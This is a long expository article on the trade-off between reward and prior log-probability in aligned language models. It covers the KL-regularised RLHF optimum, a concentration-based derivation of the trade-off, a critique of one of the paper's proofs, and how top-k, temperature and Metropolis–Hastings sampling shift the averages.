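# The trade-off between reward and likelihood in aligned language models, and how sampling adaptors affect it

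## What the trade-off claims and the terms needed to state it

An aligned language model is one that has been trained further, after its initial training on large amounts of text, to suit human preferences. A text's reward is the score that a model of those preferences gives it. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) argues that large samples of text from an aligned model with higher average reward have lower average log-probability under the model as it was before alignment. The paper also argues that sampling adaptors, rules such as top-k and nucleus sampling that change next-token probabilities during generation, determine where a sample falls on this trade-off.

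Tan and six colleagues posted their first version on 14 June 2024 as *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. The newer title comes from the version in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing held in Miami in November 2024. "Quality" in that title refers to the reward score, which is the subject of the formal result. Tan and colleagues use the word because people often rank texts by reward score, but the result does not establish whether a given reward is a good measure of quality.

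The claim rests on the probability of a whole text. A string here means a finite sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), one complete generated text. A language model p gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens so far. The probability of a string y is the product of these, including the probability of stopping at the end:

p(y) = p(stop | y) × p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

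Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If a string has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model then stops with probability 0.5, the string has probability 0.005 and log-probability −5.3. Each further token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long texts have low log-probabilities regardless of quality. For example, a hundred tokens with probability 0.3 each have a total log-probability of about −120. The trade-off concerns this total, not the average per token, so comparing two samples requires knowing how long their texts are.

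### From human preferences to the aligned model

The prior is the model before alignment. Which model that is depends on the training procedure, which is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how RLHF works. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. They have this model write pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people to pick the better answer in each pair, and fit a reward model to the choices. Then they train the language model to produce answers with high reward, while holding a copy of the fine-tuned model fixed as a reference. The prior is this fixed copy, and generally not the raw pretrained model.

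The reward model gives a string a single number r(y). Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

A reward gap of 1 therefore means that people pick the higher-reward answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Only gaps between answers to the same prompt enter the formula, so adding ten points to every answer to just one prompt would not change how well the model fits the data. The reward also combines judgments from people who often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) collects figures from two prominent RLHF projects, in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

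Training on reward alone goes wrong. The best solution then puts all probability on the single highest-scoring string, or on several if they tie, and Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the prior. They look for the model q that maximizes

(average of r(y) under q) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

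KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over y drawn from q. It is zero when the two models are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the prior, so a smaller β gives reward more relative weight.

This problem has an exact solution:

q+(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible strings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities in q+ add up to one. Putting reward and penalty under one logarithm turns the objective into −β times the average under q of log[q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. The denominator equals Z × q+(y), so the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ q+). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when q and q+ are identical, so q+ maximizes the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same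 equivalence for language-model agents.

Suppose a prior could produce only three strings, with rewards 0, 1 and 2:

| String | Prior p | Reward r | q+ with β = 1 | q+ with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, Z is about 2.15, and the best string's probability rises a lot without dominating the distribution. Halving β raises that probability to two thirds. A real model has infinitely many possible strings, so nobody can add up Z directly, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. For many purposes this does not matter, because Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt and cancels when those answers are compared.

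The word "prior" comes from Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the formula, in which p is the initial belief about strings, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and q+ is the posterior. They also distinguish two ways alignment can fail. The target distribution can be wrong, or training can fail to reach it. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, q+, which real training only approaches.

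Tan and colleagues deal with the gap by turning the formula around. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β × (log(q+(y)/p(y)) + log Z)

For string C with β = 1, the logarithm of 0.343/0.1 is 1.23 and the logarithm of Z is 0.77, which add up to the reward of 2. Anyone who has both models can compute this implicit reward, up to the unknown constant, without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues developed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, where log Z cancels because both answers share a prompt, and trains the language model directly on the pairs that people judged. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so Tan and colleagues extend their result to DPO, and to any aligned model.

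The extension requires almost no assumptions, so it guarantees little. For any two language models where the second produces only strings that the first can also produce, the formula gives a reward that makes the second the "aligned" version of the first. This reward measures how much the probability of a string rose or fell between the two models. It reflects what people like only to the extent that the preference data captured their preferences and training made the model follow them.

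Z varies from prompt to prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards lead to the same optimal model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Tan and colleagues leave the prompt out of their notation. This omission is harmless for a single prompt, but an average of rewards over many prompts includes offsets that neither the preference data nor the optimal model determines.

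### Sampling adaptors

A program generates text by drawing one token at a time from the model's next-token probabilities until it draws the stop token. A sampling adaptor changes those probabilities before each draw without changing the model's weights. The common name for these rules comes from *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023), which spells it "adapter". Most adaptors combine truncation, which keeps a set of tokens and gives all others probability zero, with scaling, which applies a function to the probabilities of the remaining tokens. The results must then be normalized to sum to one, either at every token or once over complete strings, and this choice affects what one can predict about the output.

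In the table, H is the entropy of the next-token distribution. It is the average negative log-probability and measures how uncertain the next token is.

| Adaptor | Tokens it keeps | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | All | None: this is plain sampling from the model |
| Temperature τ | All | Raises each probability to the power 1/τ; τ below 1 favours likely tokens, τ above 1 evens them out |
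| Top-k | The k most probable | None |
| Nucleus (top-p) | The smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold | None |
| η sampling | Those with probability above η, the smaller of ε and √ε × exp(−H), for a chosen ε | None |
| Locally typical | Those with log-probability closest to −H, enough of them to reach a chosen threshold | None |

Suppose the next token has four candidates, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps the first two and rescales them to 0.625 and 0.375. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three. A temperature of 0.5 keeps all four but raises the first to 0.68 and lowers the last to under 0.01. Locally typical sampling with a threshold of 0.25 keeps only the second candidate, because its log-probability is nearest to −H, and discards the most probable one. Users often combine a temperature with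 a truncation rule. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) applies the framework to a method it did not originally cover, treating the repetition penalty as an adaptor.

### Likelihood and quality in earlier work

A trade-off between reward and likelihood contradicts an old expectation. Language models learn from human writing, so one would expect more probable strings to look more like it and readers to like them better. Tan and colleagues say this intuition motivated top-k and nucleus sampling. The papers that introduced the two methods give a narrower reason. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) sampled from the ten most likely words because unrestricted sampling sometimes produces very unlikely ones, and a model continues badly from such mistakes if it wasn't trained on them. They found top-k sampling much more effective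 than beam search, which looks for the most probable text and tended to return short, generic stories.

Beam search is based on the assumption that likelier text is better. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. With GPT-2 Large, beam search repeated the same phrases, while plain sampling became incoherent. They attributed the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but have too high a combined probability, and designed nucleus sampling to exclude these tokens. They aimed for text about as predictable as human writing, rather than as predictable as possible.

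Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, found that human ratings rise with a text's likelihood up to a point and then fall. They called the range beyond that point the "likelihood trap". Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed where the turning point lies. They suggested that text seems human when its information content, measured as its negative log-probability, is close to the entropy of natural language, which is the average information content of strings that people produce. Text is dull below that level and hard to follow above it.

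The paper tested the idea on stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and news summaries from BART. For each task, five annotators rated 200 texts from every generation method. Highly rated texts fell within one standard deviation of the model's entropy more often than expected by chance, and texts inside that band had higher average ratings than those outside it. The poorly rated stories were mostly too predictable. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. It covers only English, and it uses the model's entropy in place of that of human language, which nobody can measure directly.

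By 2023 there was also an explanation of why adaptors help. Standard training heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to anything in its data, so the model gives every token a little probability in every context. In their paper on adaptors, Meister and colleagues calculated that if bad tokens hold just 0.1% of the probability at each step, a text of 200 tokens has nearly a one in five chance of including at least one. They argued that an adaptor reduces recall, the ability to produce everything a person might write, but increases precision, the share of good text among what the model does produce. Their measurements on GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo fit this explanation. Stronger adaptors generally scored better on precision and worse on recall, and intermediate settings scored best on MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity to human writing. They ran no human evaluation.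 In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has some chance of occurring in real text.

These studies looked at models without preference training, and the paradox compares single texts by their probability under the model that generates them. Tan and colleagues instead sample from the aligned model, measure probability under the prior, and compare averages over large samples. Both patterns can therefore hold at once. Among individual strings from an aligned model, the likelier ones may well have higher reward, while samples with a higher average log-probability have lower average reward. Tan and colleagues identify this reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox.

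## Deriving the trade-off from the aligned model's formula

The formal version of the trade-off is Proposition 1 in the paper by Tan and colleagues. Its proof needs only the formula for the aligned model and a basic inequality from probability theory. Taking the logarithm of q+(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z gives, for any string that the model can produce,

log q+(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

A corpus here means N strings, each an independent draw from q+. Averaging both sides over a corpus and moving log Z across gives

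average log p + (average r)/β = average log q+ + log Z

This equation holds exactly for a corpus of any size. Z is fixed, so the only term on the right-hand side that can vary between corpora is the average log-probability under the aligned model.

That average settles down as the corpus grows. Under the aligned model, a string's information content, −log q+(y), has the entropy H(q+) as its mean and a variance V, which information theorists call the varentropy. Over N independent strings, the average information content has the same mean and a variance of V/N. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity lands at a distance of ε or more from its mean with a probability of at most its variance divided by ε². Therefore

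average log p + (average r)/β lies within ε of log Z − H(q+),

except with a probability of at most V/(Nε²). This is Proposition 1. Tan and colleagues call the set of corpora whose average information content lies within ε of H(q+) the typical set. The concentration step is textbook material, and they present the result as a direct corollary of it. Their addition is to split log q+ into prior log-probability and reward.

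We can check this with a prior over three strings that have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1. Then Z ≈ 2.793, and the aligned model gives the strings probabilities of about 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, with entropy 1.004. Under the aligned model, the average prior log-probability is −1.327 and the average reward is 1.350. Their sum is 0.023, which equals log Z − H(q+) = 1.027 − 1.004. V is about 0.178, so for a corpus of 1,000 strings, the sum of the two averages differs from 0.023 by 0.05 or more at most about 7% of the time.

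The average is taken over strings, and using one very long string instead does not help. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) describes a related result for single long texts, in which the average log-probability per token of a generated text approaches minus the average next-token entropy along that text. But that entropy can differ between texts, and the result concerns the per-token average, not the total log-probability.

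### How large a corpus must be

Setting the failure probability V/(Nε²) to a chosen δ gives N = V/(δε²). If log q+ has a standard deviation of 50 across strings, then V is 2,500, and achieving ε = 1 with a 5% failure rate requires 50,000 strings. Halving ε quadruples the number of strings required. When the log-probability is known, an error of ε in the sum corresponds to an error of βε in average reward, so the same ε is a tighter requirement on reward when β is small.

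Chebyshev's inequality gives a conservative bound because it uses only the distribution's variance. If the average is close to normally distributed, as expected for large N from the central limit theorem, about 9,600 strings are enough in the same example.

V has to be measured, because no universal bound on it exists for language models. Such bounds do exist for a well-behaved family of continuous distributions, as *Optimal Concentration of Information Content For Log-Concave Densities* (2015) discusses. *EVOREFUSE* (2025), a study of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, gives a rough idea of scale. It reports ten responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 20 prompts, and the average log-probability of the responses had a variance of about 5,550 across prompts. In a corpus that mixes such prompts, the variance of log q+ would probably be at least this large, since responses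 to the same prompt also differ. With V at 5,550, the Chebyshev calculation requires 111,000 strings.

That is a guess based on 20 unusual prompts. Mixing prompts also changes the constant, because each prompt has its own Z and its own entropy. The sum then approaches the average of log Z − H(q+) over the prompts, and variation in log Z can raise or lower the sum's variance.

### When the entropy and variance are finite

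The derivation assumes that H(q+) and V are finite, but neither is finite for every distribution over strings. Tan and colleagues give a counterexample with a single symbol, in which a string of t copies has probability 1/log₂(t+1) − 1/log₂(t+2). These probabilities sum to one, but they fall so slowly with length that the entropy is infinite, which leaves no finite value on which to centre the typical set.

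Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, avoid this problem because they always have some chance of stopping. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) proves that they generate a finite text with probability one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that a Transformer's internal vectors stay within a bounded region however long the text gets, and that the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero. The probability of stopping therefore stays above some fixed c > 0, and the chance that a text reaches n tokens is at most (1−c)ⁿ. The argument does not cover models whose output layer can give tokens zero probability, and it does not automatically cover a Transformer with a truncating adaptor, which may remove the stop token.

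For models with such a c, Tan and colleagues also prove a stronger bound. The probability that the average information content misses the entropy by ε or more is at most 2 × exp(−s(ε)N), where s(ε) is a positive number that depends on the model and on ε. This falls exponentially with N, whereas Chebyshev's bound falls only as 1/N. The proof uses the Rényi entropy of order γ, which for γ below 1 is

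H_γ(p) = log(sum over all strings of p(y)^γ) / (1 − γ)

It approaches the ordinary entropy as γ approaches 1. Lower orders give more weight to the many improbable strings.

According to Proposition 3 in the appendix, a stop probability above c makes the Rényi entropy finite for every order in (0, 1], but the proof has a mistake. It bounds the sum of p(y)^γ over all strings of length n by (1−c)^(nγ). That is a valid bound for one string, but a model with K symbols has Kⁿ strings of length n, and the proof omits this factor.

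A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the proposition is false as stated. Take two equally likely symbols and a stop probability of 0.1 at every step. Each string of n symbols has probability 0.1 × 0.45ⁿ, and there are 2ⁿ of them. At order 1/2 they contribute

2ⁿ × √(0.1 × 0.45ⁿ) ≈ 0.316 × 1.342ⁿ

to the sum. The contributions grow with length, so the Rényi entropy of order 1/2 is infinite. The published bound would have capped the whole sum at about 19.5.

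The damage is limited, because the main results do not need order 1/2. In the same example the contributions shrink with length for any order above 0.868. With K symbols in general, strings of length n contribute at most (K^(1−γ) × (1−c)^γ)ⁿ, and the quantity in brackets is below one whenever γ is close enough to 1. This is enough to rescue all three conclusions:

- The ordinary entropy is finite, because it is never larger than a Rényi entropy of order below 1.
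- V is finite. As p(y) goes to zero, (log p(y))² grows more slowly than any negative power of p(y), so a finite sum at some order below 1 controls it. The paper's own proof goes through orders 1/2 and 1/4 and needs replacing.
- The exponential bound still holds, since its proof can use orders as close to 1 as necessary.

The conclusions about a Transformer prior also apply to the exact q+ if the reward has an upper limit, as Tan and colleagues assume, because q+(y) is then at most a constant times p(y).

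The repair makes the exponential bound less useful in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a stop probability that never drops below 0.001, the general argument covers only orders above about 0.9999, which keeps the guaranteed s(ε) below about 0.0001 × ε. For ε = 1 and a 5% failure rate, the bound requires at least 38,000 strings, not much fewer than the 50,000 that Chebyshev's inequality requires with V = 2,500. A real model's stop probability may be far below 0.001 in the middle of a sentence, which would lower the guaranteed rate further.

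### Whether a fixed sum is a trade-off

Tan and colleagues infer from Proposition 1 that average prior log-probability and average reward trade off linearly. If the sum is fixed, raising one part must lower the other. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether corpora from the same model ever differ enough in either part for the trade-off to matter.

When strings are sampled independently from one fixed model, average log p and average reward do not trade off across corpora once N is large, because each average converges separately. In the three-string example, average log p approaches −1.327 and average reward approaches 1.350, so large corpora gather around a single point. Their sum is therefore nearly constant, but so is every other linear combination of the two. For example, by Chebyshev's inequality, average log p *minus* average reward converges to −2.677. If the fixed sum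 implied a trade-off, the fixed difference would imply the opposite, that reward and likelihood rise together.

Small chance differences between corpora remain, and these could in principle be negatively correlated. But for independent draws, the covariance of the two averages is the covariance for single strings divided by N, and both variances shrink by the same factor. N cancels out of the correlation:

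corr(average log p, average r) = corr(log p(y), r(y))

If more likely strings from the aligned model tend to have higher reward, corpora with a higher average log-probability also tend to have higher average reward. Tan and colleagues are therefore wrong, for repeated samples from one model, to write that the trade-off is independent of the relationship between reward and probability at the string level.

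Reversing the prior in the example illustrates this. Both columns below use rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, and Proposition 1 holds in both.

| | Prior 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Prior 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward before alignment | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Average reward after alignment | 1.35 | 1.74 |
| Average log p before alignment | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Average log p after alignment | −1.33 | −0.82 |
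| log Z − H(q+) | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Correlation, for strings and for corpora | −0.998 | +0.998 |
| Slope of reward on log p across corpora | −2.2 | +2.1 |

The last row gives the slope of a line fitted to many corpora from the same aligned model. Rearranging the fixed sum gives a different prediction:

average r ≈ β × (log Z − H(q+)) − β × average log p

On a plot with average log p on the horizontal axis, this is a line of slope −β, here −1. Chance variation produces that slope only if log p and log q+ are uncorrelated among the model's strings. In the left-hand column, the correlation is strongly negative and the slope still differs from −1 by a factor of more than two.

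Corpora do fall on a line of slope −β if we select them to have different average log p but the same average log q+. Selected corpora of equal size are equally probable as ordered lists of draws from the aligned model. Among corpora selected this way, a higher average reward always comes with a lower average prior log-probability. This follows from the exact equation and doesn't require large N. But ordinary sampling almost never produces the corpora on most of the line. With the first prior, for example, a corpus with 339 copies of the worst string, 661 of the best and none of the middle one lies almost exactly on the line, well inside the typical set for any reasonable ε. The chance of drawing 1,000 strings in those proportions is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. So even though nearly every large corpus that a model produces is typical, there are many typical corpora that it almost never produces.

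The evidence therefore depends heavily on how researchers construct their corpora. In their toy experiment, Tan and colleagues spread the corpora evenly over ten bands of average prior log-probability. With real models, they get the spread by using different sampling adaptors, each of which changes the distribution and so may also change the constant.

A correlation among individuals and the corresponding correlation among group averages can have opposite signs. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson compared foreign birth and illiteracy in the 1930 United States census and found a correlation of 0.118 among individuals but −0.619 among the percentages for nine regions. Robinson derived an exact relation between the two kinds of correlation, in which the difference depends on how strongly each variable clusters by region. Such clustering occurs because people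 do not settle in regions at random. When strings are drawn independently from one model, chance alone determines which corpus each string falls in, so there is no systematic clustering. A reversal like the Simpson's paradox that Tan and colleagues report therefore needs corpora that differ by more than chance.

### What higher reward costs

Alignment does have a price, but it is a price in divergence from the prior. Writing log p as log q+ minus log(q+/p) and averaging over the aligned model gives

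average log p = −H(q+) − KL(q+ ‖ p)

In the first example this is −1.004 − 0.323 = −1.327. Average prior log-probability falls when the model moves away from the prior and rises when the model becomes less varied. Training for reward usually causes both changes. With the second prior, the loss of variety has the larger effect, so alignment raises both average reward and average prior log-probability, as the table shows.

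Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the exact exchange rate. For the optimal aligned model, the gain in average reward over the prior is

β × (KL(q+ ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q+))

The first prior gives 0.323 + 0.327 = 0.650, which is the rise from 0.70 to 1.35. No model with the same KL(q+ ‖ p) has a higher average reward. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes β as the parameter that sets a point on the trade-off between reward and KL. That trade-off applies across models with different values of β and does not constrain samples from any one of them.

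A second theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues can be used to calculate how alignment changes likelihood. For any score on strings, the change in its average from the prior to the aligned model equals the covariance, under the prior, between that score and exp(r/β)/Z. They use the theorem to study a second reward, but it also applies when the score is log p. Alignment therefore lowers average prior log-probability exactly when log p and exp(r/β) have a negative covariance under the prior. A developer can estimate this covariance before any training. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough to estimate the reward gain, though small values of β required more.

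The same experiments used a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model to answer harmful prompts safely. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, stayed well below the formula's optimal reward at every level of divergence tested. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the prior and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the optimum throughout.

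*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives some theoretical support for the success of best-of-n. It proves that the divergence of best-of-n from q+, divided by text length, goes to zero as texts get longer. The proof assumes that each token depends on a limited context, that rewards add up along the text, and that n grows exponentially with length. The divergence for whole strings can still grow, so this result does not establish that best-of-n samples have the same constant as q+.

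For a trained model q that differs from q+, average log p plus average reward/β still converges if its variance is finite, but to

log Z − H(q) − KL(q ‖ q+)

The last term measures how far training missed its target, and computing it requires knowing Z. Replacing the reward model's score with the implicit reward makes the original formula exact again, but the proposition is then about the implicit reward rather than the score.

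## Predicting what a sampling adaptor will do

A sampling adaptor turns the aligned model into a new distribution over strings. Predicting the average reward and average prior log-probability of its output requires knowing that distribution, which depends on where the normalization happens.

### Local and global normalization

Standard software normalizes locally, at every token. Tan and colleagues also define a globally normalized version of every adaptor. It scores a string by multiplying its tokens' changed probabilities without normalizing them, then divides that score by the total of the scores of all complete strings.

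An example in their appendix shows that the two methods can rank strings differently. The model starts with a or b, each with probability 0.5. After an a, the probabilities of a, b, c and the stop token are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. After a b, they are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Top-2 sampling therefore keeps only a and the stop token after an a, and only b and the stop token after a b.

| String | Score before normalization | Product of the kept probabilities | Local probability | Global probability |
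|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0.032 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.0625 | 0.055 |
| bbb | 0.024 | 0.7³ = 0.343 | 0.0700 | 0.041 |

Local normalization divides each string's score by the probability the adaptor kept along that string. Top-2 sampling removes more probability after a b than after an a, so the score of bbb increases more and ends up above that of aaa. Global normalization divides both scores by the same number, about 0.583, and preserves their order.

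If an adaptor only removes tokens, the globally normalized version is the original model conditioned on never drawing a removed token. In principle, one could sample from it by generating texts without the adaptor and discarding any that contain a token the adaptor would have removed. In the example, this would keep 58% of texts. But if the removed tokens hold 5% of the probability at every step, it would keep fewer than one in 28,000 texts of 200 tokens.

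Local normalization can also produce a model that may never stop, if the adaptor keeps removing the stop token. Global normalization avoids this as long as the total score of all finite strings is finite, which Tan and colleagues assume. The assumption holds for truncation and for temperatures below 1, because neither raises a string's score above its original probability. It can fail for temperatures above 1. In the earlier model with two equally likely symbols and a stop probability of 0.1, the total is infinite at any temperature above about 1.15, so no globally normalized distribution exists there. A cap on text length makes the total finite, but in this model a high cap then puts most of the probability on texts near the maximum length. Tan and colleagues suggest high temperatures as a way to get higher reward, so this case matters for their argument.

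### Correcting local samples with Metropolis–Hastings

Nobody can add up the global total for a real language model. Tan and colleagues get around this with the independent Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of scores:

1. Draw a string with the locally normalized adaptor and make it the current string.
2. Draw a proposal in the same way, independently of the current string.
3. Divide the proposal's global score by its local probability, do the same for the current string, and divide the first result by the second.
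4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the ratio is larger, the proposal becomes the current string. Otherwise the current string stays.
5. Add the current string to the corpus, even if it is a repeat, and return to step 2.

For a truncating adaptor, the ratio in step 3 is the proposal's product of kept probabilities divided by the current string's. The algorithm accepts a move from aaa to bbb with probability 0.343/0.512 ≈ 0.67. For a move from bbb to aaa, the ratio is about 1.49, so the algorithm always accepts. Local sampling proposes bbb about 1.12 times as often as aaa, and rejecting about a third of the moves from aaa to bbb restores the 4:3 ratio of the original scores.

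The corpus approaches the global distribution as the number of draws grows. Repeats make neighbouring strings correlated, so Tan and colleagues check for convergence with Cramér's V, a measure of association between categories.

The ratio can be extreme for long texts. If an adaptor kept 0.8 of the probability at each step of one 100-token text and 0.7 at each step of another, the algorithm would accept a move from the first to the second about once in 600,000 attempts. The acceptance rate is high only when the product of kept probabilities varies little between texts. Tan and colleagues measured acceptance rates above 95% and concluded that local adaptors approximate global ones well.

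### Moving a truncation rule to the prior

The claim that adaptors control the trade-off rests on a short derivation about truncation. Let F(y) be 1 if the adaptor keeps every token of the string y, including the final stop, and 0 otherwise. Global truncation of the aligned model gives y the score F(y) × q+(y). Substituting the formula for q+ gives

F(y) × q+(y) ∝ [F(y) × p(y)] × exp(r(y)/β)

The term in square brackets is y's score when the same adaptor truncates the prior. Truncating the aligned model is therefore the same as truncating the prior and then aligning it with the same reward and β. Tan and colleagues infer that top-k sampling raises average prior log-probability, and that reward must fall because of the trade-off.

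Tan and colleagues describe the result as an intuition from a simplified setting. The derivation assumes that the adaptor does not scale the probabilities, which rules out temperature. It also assumes that alignment leaves the set of tokens the adaptor keeps unchanged in every context. This second assumption is strong, because alignment works by changing which tokens are likely.

The three-string example from the derivation of Proposition 1, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, shows how much the second assumption matters. Suppose each string is a single token, after which the model stops with probability 1. Alignment reverses the order of the strings' probabilities, so top-2 sampling keeps the strings with rewards 0 and 1 if it ranks them by the prior, and those with rewards 1 and 2 if it ranks them by the aligned model.

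| Sampling from the aligned model | Average log p | Average reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | −1.33 | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| Top-2, going by the prior's probabilities | −1.01 | 0.62 | −0.39 |
| Top-2, going by the aligned model's probabilities | −1.47 | 1.64 | 0.18 |

Applying top-k to the prior's probabilities gives the result that Tan and colleagues expect. But real software applies it to the probabilities of the model generating the text, here the aligned model, and in that case log p falls and reward rises.

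### The adaptor also changes the constant

Even when alignment does not change the kept tokens, the last step of the argument has a gap. Higher prior log-probability necessarily lowers reward only if the sum in Proposition 1 stays the same, and the table shows that truncation changes it. The sum for an adapted model converges to a different constant, as it does for an imperfectly trained model.

If the rewards are reversed to 2, 1 and 0, both assumptions hold, because the prior and the aligned model now rank the strings in the same order. Top-2 sampling then raises average log p from −0.82 to −0.79 and average reward from 1.74 to 1.82.

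In the first version of the paper, Tan and colleagues wrote that an adaptor controls the trade-off correctly only if the constant stays unchanged. To ensure this, they used Metropolis–Hastings with the unadapted aligned model as the target. This defeats the purpose, because a corpus that converges to the aligned model has the aligned model's averages, whichever adaptor supplied the proposals. A temperature setting would therefore have no effect in the long run. Truncation would still have an effect, but only because the proposals never contain a removed token. The algorithm then converges to the aligned model restricted to the strings that truncation allows, which is the globally truncated model and has a different constant.

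The final version makes the globally normalized adapted model the target. The adaptor now keeps its effect, but the text no longer states the requirement of a fixed constant and gives no argument in its place. The new target does fix the truncation derivation. The first version divided each string's score by a normalizer that depended on the string, then dropped the normalizer as if it were a constant. It also replaced the aligned model's kept tokens with the prior's without stating an assumption. Both versions report the same correlation of −0.93 between average log-probability and average reward in their main experiment, even though their targets differ.

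### How temperature moves the two averages

For temperature with global normalization, we can calculate the direction of both changes exactly. Tan and colleagues do not make this calculation. Write λ = 1/τ, so that cooling the model raises λ. The adapted model is

q_λ(y) ∝ q+(y)^λ ∝ exp(λ × [log p(y) + r(y)/β])

Temperature affects both the prior and the reward. Lowering it is equivalent to sharpening the prior and lowering β at the same time, so applying it to the prior alone doesn't have the same effect.

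In a distribution of this form, the average of any quantity f changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance of f with the expression in square brackets. Putting in reward and prior log-probability for f gives

rate for average reward = Cov(r, log p) + Var(r)/β

rate for average log p = Var(log p) + Cov(r, log p)/β

The variances and covariance are taken over strings drawn from the model at its current temperature. The table applies the rule to a prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with β = 1, for three sets of rewards. It gives the rates at τ = 1 and averages that show the effect of halving the temperature.

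| Rewards of the three strings | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cov(r, log p) | 0.133 | −0.061 | −0.263 |
| Rate for average reward | 0.410 | −0.034 | 0.323 |
| Rate for average log p | 0.198 | 0.080 | −0.144 |
| Average reward, τ = 1 to 0.5 | 1.74 to 1.95 | 0.165 to 0.132 | 1.35 to 1.62 |
| Average log p, τ = 1 to 0.5 | −0.82 to −0.72 | −1.09 to −1.01 | −1.33 to −1.45 |

When the likelier strings also have higher reward, as with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, cooling raises both average reward and average log p. When the likelier strings have lower reward, the effect depends on whether reward or log p varies more. With rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, reward varies less than log p, so cooling raises average log p and lowers average reward, which is the direction Tan and colleagues predict. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, reward varies more, so cooling raises average reward and lowers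 average log p.

Cooling can never lower both average log p and average reward. As the model cools, the average of log p + r/β changes at a rate equal to the variance of log p + r/β, which is never negative. Lowering the global temperature therefore moves corpora to a higher line, rather than along the line of slope −β from Proposition 1.

The rule conflicts with the paper's account of Simpson's paradox, which requires reward and log p to be positively correlated among strings from the aligned model. If they are, both terms in both rates are positive, and lowering the temperature raises reward. Yet Tan and colleagues predict that higher temperatures give higher reward, and report finding this in real models. Global temperature cannot produce that result for a prompt whose strings have the positive correlation.

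### Evidence from power distributions

Ordinary software applies temperature locally, so the rule is useful only if we know how far local and global temperature differ. Research on reasoning has examined this difference since 2025 by studying power distributions, which give each string a probability proportional to p(y)^α. Sampling from a power distribution is the same as global temperature sampling with α = 1/τ.

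Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature at every token does not produce the power distribution. Lowering the temperature weights each token by adding up the probabilities of all its continuations and then raising the sum to the power α. The power distribution raises each continuation's probability to the power α before adding. It therefore favours tokens that lead to a few very likely strings over tokens that lead to many moderately likely ones.

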